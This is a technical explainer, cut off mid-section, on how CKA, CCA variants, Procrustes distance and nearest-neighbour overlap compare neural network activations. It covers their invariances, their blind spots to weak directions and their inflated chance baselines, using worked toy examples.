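# Reliability of CKA and other representational similarity indices for comparing neural networks

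## What is compared when two networks are compared from the inside

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and each position in that list is one unit, or neuron. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with very different activations, so researchers who want to know how similar the networks are internally need a way to compare their activations.

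A representational similarity index is a rule that turns the activations of two networks on the same inputs into one number. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to replace earlier indices based on correlation. By then, neuroscientists had worked on the same problem for more than a decade, comparing brain areas, individuals, species, and eventually brains with artificial networks.

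### The matrix of activations

All of these methods start from a matrix X that records the responses of a layer's p units to n inputs. Each of the n rows holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each of the p columns holds one unit's response to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines this matrix as the layer's representation.

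The second network gets the same inputs in the same order, so row 5 corresponds to the same input in both matrices. The columns don't correspond, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. The matrices also depend on the inputs, so a similarity score describes the two networks only on the set of inputs used.

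A layer with two units might produce activations of (7, 3) for one input, (1, 3) for a second and (4, 0) for a third. The first unit averages 4 and the second averages 2. Most indices first centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average, which here leaves (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2). They remove the averages because these carry no information about how the inputs differ, and because the next layer can absorb any constant offset in its own constant term.

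From the centred matrix one can build a table of how similar the inputs are to each other within this one network. The entry for two inputs is the inner product of their rows: multiply unit by unit and add up. For inputs 1 and 2 that gives 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8. The full table, with n rows and n columns, is the Gram matrix, written XXᵀ; neuroscientists call it a representational similarity matrix. Here it is

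| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | −8 | −2 |
| Input 2 | −8 | 10 | −2 |
| Input 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Without centring, the three off-diagonal values would have been 16, 28 and 4, all positive, simply because all the activations are zero or above.

The Gram matrix is useful because it has no rows or columns for individual units. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) write it as a sum with one term per unit, so reordering the units does not change it. The matrix's size depends only on the number of inputs, so a layer with 500 units and a layer with 4,000 give matrices of the same size for the same inputs. CKA is based on comparing these matrices instead of the activations themselves.

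The centred rows form a cloud of n points in a space with one axis per unit. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is widest, the second is the widest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance of a component measures the spread of the points along it. In the example, the components coincide with the two units, and the sums of squares along them are 18 and 6, so the first component has 75% of the variance. These sums are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so the widest directions contribute most to the table of similarities.

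In real networks, variance can be far more concentrated. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured this concentration in the final layer of several language models. Two directions carry 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 units, while in Pythia-70m, which has 512, it takes 309. High-variance directions may also have little effect on the output. When Quemy shifted GPT-2's final activations along the eight directions with the most variance, the predicted distribution over next words changed by 0.12 nats (a unit of divergence between distributions). Shifts of the same size changed it by 0.56 nats along random directions and by 6.0 nats along directions chosen for their effect on the output. An index that weights directions by their variance, as CKA does, can therefore depend almost entirely on parts of the activations that barely affect the output.

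### Why the activations cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting one matrix from the other fails as a way to compare separately trained networks, even when the matrices have the same shape. The two-unit layer shows why. In network A, this layer feeds a single output with weights 1 and 2, so the first input produces 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13. We can compare network A with two others.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
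|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, input 1 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 7, 10 |
| Activations, input 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Activations, input 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Next layer's weights | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3 | 13, 7, 4 | 13, 7, 4 | 13, 7, 4 |
| Gram entries for pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | −8, −2, −2 | −8, −2, −2 | −17, −8, 4 |
| Variance on first principal component | 75% | 75% | 93% |

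Network B is network A with its two units swapped, along with the weights attached to them. The two networks compute the same function, but subtracting B's activations from A's on three inputs gives (4, −4), (−2, 2) and (4, −4). Because training starts from random weights, which unit ends up with which role is a matter of chance. A layer's p units can be ordered in p! ways without changing what the network computes.

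Network C's first unit is the same as A's first unit, and its second is the sum of A's two units. C's activations are XQ, where Q is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights are Q⁻¹W instead of W. The outputs are the same for any invertible Q, because XQQ⁻¹W = XW. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use this transformation in *Not all solutions are created equal* to move through the solutions of a two-layer linear network. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that deeper networks inherit the symmetries of each pair of adjacent layers.

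Swapping the units in B left the Gram matrix unchanged, as would any rotation or reflection of the activations, because these preserve inner products. The mixing in C did change it, and inputs 2 and 3, which have a negative inner product in A, have a positive one in C. Judged by their Gram matrices alone, A and C organise the three inputs differently, although their outputs are the same. Researchers disagree about whether an index should count such a pair as the same. An index can be made invariant to every Q, on the grounds that the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this because different Q affect gradient descent differently, and because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, which such an index ignores.

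Which transformations leave a real network's output unchanged depends on what surrounds the layer. The next layer's weights can undo any Q, but the layer itself must also be able to produce the mixed activations, and a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately usually prevents that. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) identifies these transformations for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Inside its feed-forward layers, with the GELU nonlinearity, only reordering the units preserves the output exactly. The residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its result, allows any rotation once some of the normalisation is folded into the neighbouring weights. Within an attention head, any invertible matrix applied in the query projection can be undone in the key projection, and the same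 holds for the value and output projections.

There is decent evidence that these symmetries account for much of the apparent difference between trained networks. The loss normally rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two independently trained transformers. After Theus and colleagues aligned the networks using the wider set of symmetries, the rise became small or vanished for both vision transformers and GPT-2 models. Reordering units alone often did not remove it.

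Rotating a network's internal representations leaves its outputs unchanged only if the next layer compensates for the rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) rotates a transformer's residual stream and finds that the outputs stay the same to about fourteen decimal places when the following projections are rotated to match, but change when they are not.

Subtraction makes more sense for a model and its own fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so unit 5 in the fine-tuned model is still recognisable as unit 5 in the original, and some interpretability methods analyse the raw difference. However, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the direction that represents a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and the difference then looks like a new feature.

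### Probes

Another way to examine a representation is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, adds a constant and picks the class with the highest value. High accuracy shows that a linear map can extract the information, but not that later layers use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising, so the usual check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the accuracies.

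Probes and Gram matrices measure different things. A linear probe can absorb Q⁻¹ into its weights, just as the next layer can, so it does equally well on networks A and C if we ignore the effects of regularisation. Two layers can therefore hold the same linearly readable information and still get a CKA score well below 1.

### Representational and functional similarity

Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is how similar two networks' activations are. Functional similarity is how similarly the networks behave, measured from their outputs. Outputs are much easier to compare because each column has a fixed meaning. Column 3, for example, is the probability of "cat" in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that this also makes indices designed for hidden layers unsuitable for comparing outputs. An index that ignores column order would give a perfect score to two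 classifiers that always choose different classes, if relabeling one classifier's classes would make their outputs match.

Splitting a network at a layer shows how the two kinds of similarity are related. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) write the network as a representation map R, from the input to the layer's activations, followed by a task map T, from the activations to the output. The output for input x is T(R(x)). If two networks give different outputs, they must differ in R, T or both. At the last hidden layer, T is only the final readout.

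The converse does not hold, since networks A and C have equal outputs but unequal representations. This also happens outside toy examples and linear layers. Theiss and colleagues built nonlinear networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

A high score does not guarantee similar outputs either. Attaching network A's weights, 1 and 2, to network B's activations without swapping the weights changes the outputs from 13, 7 and 4 to 17, 5 and 8, which reverses the ranking of inputs 2 and 3. The Gram matrices of the two hidden layers are still identical, so the CKA between the layers is exactly 1. A high score also does not establish that the representations are alike in the respect the researcher cares about, because the index may not detect the difference or the chosen inputs may not reveal it. The choice of inputs affects functional comparisons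 too, because two classifiers can agree on a set of easy images and disagree on unusual ones.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to contradict this by proving that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but the result depends on its definitions. It counts two representations as representationally similar if they preserve the same information about the entire input, and as functionally similar if they preserve only the information a given task needs. The implication follows easily, because the information a task needs is part of the information about the input. CKA does not test whether two representations preserve the same information, and a network's actual readout may ignore information that its activations preserve.

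Csiszárik and colleagues use "functional similarity" in a second sense, to mean that one network can do its task when fed another network's activations through a small connecting layer, a technique called model stitching. Two networks can pass that test and still give different answers when each runs on its own, so here the term always refers to similarity of outputs.

### What people use the scores for

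CKA was originally used on neural networks to match their layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts, then looked for the layer of one copy that was most similar to each layer of another. The most similar layer should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the older indices based on canonical correlation.

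Researchers also use these scores to compare architectures, including networks of different depth or width. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The classification accuracy of probes also stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Finding a pattern that a second method can then check is a good use of an index.

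Other comparisons follow a single network over time. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports CKA between a pretrained model and each checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, and treats a falling score as a sign that the representations are drifting from those of the pretrained model. A high score between two released models can also suggest that one derives from the other's weights, but this inference requires some idea of how high unrelated models would score on the same inputs.

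Finally, two versions of the same model can be compared to measure how far it has changed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared four language models layer by layer before and after fine-tuning, with CKA among their measures, and separately estimated which components the models relied on for the new task. The layers that had changed most were largely not the ones containing those components. An index can measure how much each layer changed, but finding out which changes matter to behaviour requires intervening on the network.

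## How CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance are computed and what each ignores

The common indices start from two centred matrices, X and Y, which hold the activations of p₁ and p₂ units, respectively, on the same n inputs. The indices differ mainly in how heavily they weight each direction of variation. A direction's strength is its singular value, the square root of the sum of squares along that principal component. Network A in the toy example had sums of squares of 18 and 6, so its singular values are about 4.2 and 2.4. Each component also has a pattern across the inputs, which consists of the n values the inputs take along it, scaled to length 1. Two representations share a direction if the same pattern occurs in both, whichever units produce it.

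### Canonical correlation and its two variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds shared patterns and ignores their strength. It takes a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units, choosing the weights that maximize the correlation, ρ₁, between the two resulting lists of n values. It then finds the next most correlated pair of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

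In practice, software first whitens each matrix. It replaces X by a matrix X̂ whose columns span the same patterns but are uncorrelated and have length 1, and does the same for Y. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of ŶᵀX̂. The usual summary is their mean,

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) / p₁,

where p₁ is the size of the smaller layer. Some papers average the squared correlations instead.

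Whitening sets every singular value to 1, which removes any stretching or mixing of the units. CCA therefore gives X and XQ the same score for every invertible matrix Q. The activations of networks A and C differ only by such a matrix, so their CCA score is 1.

CCA also counts a direction that is almost pure noise as much as the strongest one. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *SVCCA* by removing weak directions first. Their method, singular vector CCA, keeps just enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance. It then runs CCA on those components and divides the sum of the correlations by the smaller of the two layers' component counts. A few directions may be enough for a network to work, since accuracy hardly changed when Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to the top 25 directions found by SVCCA.

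The SVCCA paper justifies its SVD step by comparing a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers. Both larger layers contain all 50 directions, but their other 150 directions are noise in one layer and useful in the other. CCA alone gives the same correlations for both, whereas the SVD step keeps more components in the layer with 200 useful directions. The final SVCCA score doesn't reflect this difference, because dividing the sum of the correlations by the smaller dimension gives 1 in both cases. SVCCA scores should therefore be reported with the number of components kept for each layer.

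Truncation also weakens the invariance. Mixing the units with an invertible Q can push a direction below the 99% threshold, so the score stays the same only if the same directions are kept. The threshold is also somewhat ambiguous, because the main text of *SVCCA* describes 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them, which usually keeps more directions.

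Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its own final state were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They took the unsettled directions to be mostly noise, in which case a plain mean understates the similarity. Their replacement is

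PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern on X's side and xⱼ is the activation of X's unit j across the inputs, so a pattern counts for more if X's units contain more of it. In a synthetic test with a known amount of shared signal, the plain mean fell quickly as the number of noise dimensions grew, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely changed.

PWCCA's weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y usually changes the score. Any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves the score unchanged, but rotating X can change the weights because they are sums of absolute values over X's units. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, which appears to be a mistake because a sum over units does not depend on their order. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into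 the R² of a linear regression that predicts X from Y, so PWCCA roughly measures how much of X one can recover linearly from Y.

### What goes wrong when a layer is wide

Ignoring every invertible linear map is reasonable because the next layer's weights can undo it. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index that does this can't distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

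Suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows and p ≥ n columns. We can add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. An index that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give X and XA the same score against any third representation Z, so it must give X and Y the same score too. Y can be any matrix that meets these conditions, so the index would give a trained layer and random numbers the same score.

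Centring the activations makes each column sum to zero, which removes one dimension, so n − 1 units are enough to give a CCA of 1 on n inputs. The toy networks have two units and three inputs, so they meet this condition. Networks A and C get a CCA of 1, but so would A and any other layer whose two units are not multiples of each other after centring.

Real layers easily reach this limit. A convolutional layer with 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 16,384 units if every position counts separately, but the standard test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, has only 10,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues add that it seems odd for a similarity index to need more examples than the network was trained on.

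### Centered kernel alignment

CKA avoids the problem by leaving the singular values as they are. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The numerator has two equivalent readings. It is the sum of squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, and it is also what one gets by multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up. For networks A and C this sum is 684. The squared entries of A's own Gram matrix sum to 360 and those of C's to 1,548, so CKA = 684 / √(360 × 1,548) ≈ 0.92.

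CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the units doesn't change CKA because the Gram matrices stay the same, and dividing by the matrices' norms cancels any overall scaling. One can compute it from unit-by-unit or input-by-input matrices, whichever are smaller, without a matrix decomposition.

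The numerator divided by (n − 1)² is called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic originally designed to test whether two variables are independent. Debiased CKA uses a different estimator of HSIC in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, which removes most of the similarity that arises by chance when there are few inputs.

The kernel in CKA is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. Linear CKA uses the inner product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs' activations. It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. RBF CKA computes a table of these values for each network, K for the first and L for the second, centres the rows and columns of both, and takes the cosine as before. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity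 falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which also means that multiplying all of a network's activations by the same constant doesn't change the index.

We can see how CKA relates to CCA by writing both in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the patterns of X's and Y's components, and λᵢ and μⱼ the sums of squares along them. Then

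mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

CKA and CCA both add up the overlaps between all pairs of principal components from the two representations. CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components, and CCA does not. SVCCA and PWCCA also try to give low-variance components less weight, but CKA does so symmetrically.

### The layer-matching test

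CKA became popular largely because of the layer-matching test on ten copies of a small convolutional image classifier. Kornblith and colleagues left out the final output layer, leaving nine layers, so guessing would correctly match a layer to its counterpart about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, taking activations from four places within each sublayer.

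| Index | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct (range over four places) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the denominator) | 22.2 | not tested |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
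| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA is far more accurate than the CCA-based methods, which do about as well as guessing. Changing SVCCA's 99% threshold did not help. Without its denominator, CKA's accuracy falls from 99.3% to 22.2%.

People cite the transformer results much less. In those results, every index does far better than chance, and plain mean CCA beats linear CKA at three of the four places. This is probably because the comparisons used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in such a layer, so CCA was far from the conditions under which it fails. I read the test as strong evidence against CCA for wide layers with limited data, but weak evidence that CKA is better in general.

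The test also assumes that layers in the same position are the most alike, and it left out Procrustes distance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar comparison that included it, using pairs of BERT language models with different random initializations. CKA could distinguish a layer's counterpart in the other model from layers three positions away in the same model. Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers, and PWCCA failed at every gap.

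### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance treats the two representations as clouds of n points, turns one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the gap that remains. The usual recipe is to centre both matrices, divide each by its norm ‖·‖ so that both have size 1, and find the rotation or reflection Q that makes ‖X − YQ‖ smallest. No search is needed, because the best Q follows directly from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. If s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, then

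squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2s.

The squared Procrustes distance is 0 for a perfect fit and 2 for representations with nothing in common. For networks A and C, the singular values of XᵀY sum to 30 before scaling, and the norms of X and Y are √24 and √42. This gives s = 30 / √(24 × 42) ≈ 0.945 and a squared distance of 2 − 2s ≈ 0.11. CKA squares the same singular values before adding them, which gives the earlier 684.

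If the two layers have different widths, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Skipping the division by the norm makes the distance sensitive to overall scale, which may be useful when comparing two versions of the same model.

CCA is a Procrustes comparison of whitened matrices. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses this to define a family of distances with a parameter α that controls the amount of whitening. Setting α = 0 whitens completely and gives CCA, α = 1 leaves the singular values unchanged and gives Procrustes, and values in between whiten partially.

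Procrustes and CKA both ignore rotations, so neither depends on which unit does what. Comparing individual neurons requires a stricter index. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes one that matches units to units, and it works for layers of different widths because it can split a unit's match among several others.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations gives upper and lower bounds on the average difference between the outputs of linear decoders (probes) trained on them. The distance can therefore be interpreted in terms of decoding as well as geometry, although the paper describes what would make one index "better" than another as an open question.

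### Why Procrustes is a true distance and CKA is not

A distance, or metric, must be zero only between equivalent objects, be the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from X to Z is never longer than going through Y. Researchers often use 1 − CKA as a dissimilarity, but it violates the triangle inequality.

Suppose one layer responds only to whether an image shows an animal, another only to whether it is red, and a third to both equally strongly, with the two properties uncorrelated. The third layer has a CKA of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each of the others, so its distance from each, measured as 1 − CKA, is about 0.29. The animal layer and the red layer have a CKA of 0, so the distance between them is 1, far more than the sum of their distances to the third layer (0.29 + 0.29).

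Williams and colleagues point out that the angle itself, the arccosine of CKA, avoids this problem. It is 45° for each step and 90° for the whole way, and it is a proper metric. Taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar, so rankings stay the same.

Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality because rotations preserve distances. Suppose we rotate Y to fit X as closely as possible, then rotate Z to fit the rotated Y. Z is still d(Y, Z) away from Y, so its distance from X is at most d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z). The best direct rotation of Z onto X gives a distance no larger than this. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the inequality still holds when the networks have different sizes. Linear regression does not even satisfy symmetry, because predicting X from Y can be easy when predicting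 Y from X is impossible.

The Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but its square, which many papers report, does not. In the animal example, the distances are 0.77, 0.77 and 1.41, which satisfy the inequality, but squaring them gives 0.59, 0.59 and 2, which violate it.

The triangle inequality matters for clustering many networks or drawing a map of them, since many algorithms for these tasks assume it. Williams and colleagues counted violations for a dissimilarity equal to half the squared Procrustes distance. Among recordings from 48 mouse brain regions, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among early layers of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were. Switching to the proper metric also changed how the brain regions clustered. They did not publish a count for CKA.

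### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap discards the distances and keeps only which inputs are nearest neighbours. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in X that are also among its k nearest neighbours in Y, averaged over all n inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its expected value for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1).

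This index became prominent through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that large models are converging on similar representations. The researchers had tried CKA first but found only a very weak trend, and they considered its notion of alignment too strict for their purpose. The choice of index therefore affects how strong the evidence for convergence looks.

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree completely. If we stretch all the distances in a representation unevenly but keep their order, every neighbour list stays the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that this stretching can bring CKA close to zero when the inputs vary along few effective directions. Neighbour overlap, however, does not measure how the groups of neighbours are arranged relative to each other.

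### One example on every index

An example dataset has 16 images, one for each combination of four properties: animal or vehicle, red or blue, large or small, and facing left or right. Representation X has one unit per property. The animal/vehicle unit takes the value +2.5 or −2.5 and the other three take +0.75 or −0.75, so X has singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3.

We compare X with two altered versions of it. In the faded version, the three weaker units are at ±0.25, so the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. In the collapsed version, those three units are always 0, so the singular values are 10, 0, 0 and 0. A linear probe could read all four properties from X and from the faded version, but only one from the collapsed version.

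Because the patterns are shared, the formulas become short. With singular values aᵢ and bᵢ,

CKA = Σaᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σaᵢ⁴ · Σbᵢ⁴)

s = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²).

For the faded version, CKA is 10,027 / √(10,243 × 10,003) ≈ 0.991, and s is 109 / √(127 × 103) ≈ 0.953, so the squared Procrustes distance is 0.094.

| Index | X and the faded version | X and the collapsed version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.25 or 1 |
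| SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 1 | at most 0.53, or 1 |
| Linear regression R², predicting X | 1 | 0.79 |
| Linear CKA | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0.094 | 0.225 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 3 | 1 | about 0.43 |

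Linear CKA falls by only 0.009 when three of the four properties weaken to a third of their strength, and by another 0.003 when they disappear. Procrustes distance more than doubles from the first case to the second.

The CCA entry for the collapsed version depends on which representation's number of dimensions the sum of canonical correlations is divided by. The only canonical correlation is 1, so dividing by X's four dimensions gives 0.25, and dividing by the collapsed version's one dimension gives 1. PWCCA has the same ambiguity. SVCCA always divides by the smaller number, so it gives a perfect score to a representation that keeps only one of X's four dimensions.

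The result for RBF CKA depends on σ. A wide kernel behaves like linear CKA, while a narrow one responds strongly to both changes. However, σ = 0.2 was also the worst setting for RBF CKA in the layer-matching test. The fading does not affect the neighbour overlap. In the collapsed version, each image has seven others at distance zero, so which three count as nearest depends on how the software breaks ties, and 0.43 is the average overlap for random choices. With k = 7, the overlap would be 1.

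When two representations share only some of their directions, CCA counts each direction equally, Procrustes weights it by its variance, and CKA weights it by its variance squared. Suppose both representations have singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3. If they share only the strong direction and the rest are unrelated, mean CCA is 0.25, s is 0.79 and CKA is 0.98. If they share only the three weak directions, mean CCA is 0.75, s is 0.21 and CKA is 0.02.

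Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA or Procrustes similarity to a reference dataset. With both scores, the optimised data reproduced the reference dataset's strongest component first. The second component followed early with Procrustes, but with CKA it appeared only once the score was already very high. On one neural dataset, they also found that a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

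*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 forces a small Procrustes error, but the CKA required can be very close to 1. For example, suppose a layer has one direction with singular value 10 and a hundred with singular value 1, so that the weak directions together hold half the variance. If all hundred are deleted, the CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.995, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.59. Ding and colleagues tested whether weak directions matter to the network by deleting components from real models.

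### Details that change the number

For convolutional layers, the rows must first be defined. Each image produces a grid of positions with several channels at each. If the grid is flattened into one long row, rotations can mix positions, so an index that ignores rotations also ignores any fixed scrambling of the image layout. Williams and colleagues demonstrate this with images of digits, where a flattened comparison treats scrambled and intact versions as identical. Giving each position its own row, with only the channels as columns, preserves the layout and takes much less computation, but the grids must match. In language models, the rows are usually tokens.

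The names of measures are unreliable too. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages and found that naming and implementation vary between packages. A "Procrustes" score for X and its faded version could be 0.094 (squared distance), 0.31 (distance) or 0.95 (the value of s), and readers have to guess which one a paper reports if it doesn't give the formula.

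| Index | Changes that leave it the same | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map; shifts | How strong a direction is; all differences, once a layer has about as many units as there are inputs |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts; other linear maps only if the same components survive the cut | Everything below the cut; strength above it; directions that only the larger layer has |
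| PWCCA | For X: reordering, uniform scaling, shifts. For Y: any invertible linear map | Directions that only Y has; the score depends on which layer is X |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | Weak directions, even when there are many of them; which unit does what |
| RBF CKA (σ set from the median distance) | Same as linear CKA | Large σ: same as linear CKA. Small σ: how far apart distant inputs are |
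| Procrustes distance (centred, size 1) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | Weak directions, though less than CKA; which unit does what |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (ordinary distances) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts, and any distortion that keeps the order of distances | Actual distances; everything beyond the k nearest neighbours |

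## How many inputs are needed and how much similarity arises by chance

Standard CKA gives a positive score to unrelated representations, which ought to score 0, and with many units and few inputs that score can come close to 1. An index's null baseline is the value it takes for unrelated representations. This baseline depends on the layers and the number of inputs, so a CKA of 0.8 may be strong evidence of similarity in one comparison and no evidence in another.

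### Where chance similarity comes from

Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with n inputs and p units each. CKA multiplies their Gram matrices entry by entry. The off-diagonal entries compare different inputs and are positive as often as negative, so their products roughly cancel. The diagonal entries compare each input with itself. Each is a sum of p squares and comes to about p in both matrices, so the n diagonal products add about np² to the numerator even though X and Y have nothing in common. The squared entries of either Gram matrix sum to about np(p + n + 1), which gives the denominator. The result is

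chance CKA ≈ np² / np(p + n + 1) = p / (p + n + 1).

With 4,096 units, this is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the CKA expected by chance between layers of different widths: √(p₁/(p₁ + n + 1)) × √(p₂/(p₂ + n + 1)), where n is the number of inputs and p₁ and p₂ are the widths. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula, CKA rises from 0.07 for the narrowest to 0.71 for the widest. CKA can rise in the same way when one brain region is compared with progressively wider network layers.

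Chance similarity also inflates other indices. For unrelated representations, mean squared CCA averages p/(n − 1), where p is the size of the larger layer, so two 768-unit layers score 0.77 with 1,000 inputs. Procrustes distance is measured after finding the best rotation, and some rotation will slightly align even random data. For random matrices with many more inputs than units, the overlap s is about 0.85√(p/n). With 1,000 units and 10,000 inputs, that is roughly 0.27, compared with 0.09 for CKA. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. Its baseline is k/(n − 1) regardless of layer width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

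### Why real activations are inflated less

Real units are correlated with each other, so a layer's activations vary mostly in a few directions. For CKA, the relevant count is the effective dimension. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure it with the participation ratio,

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

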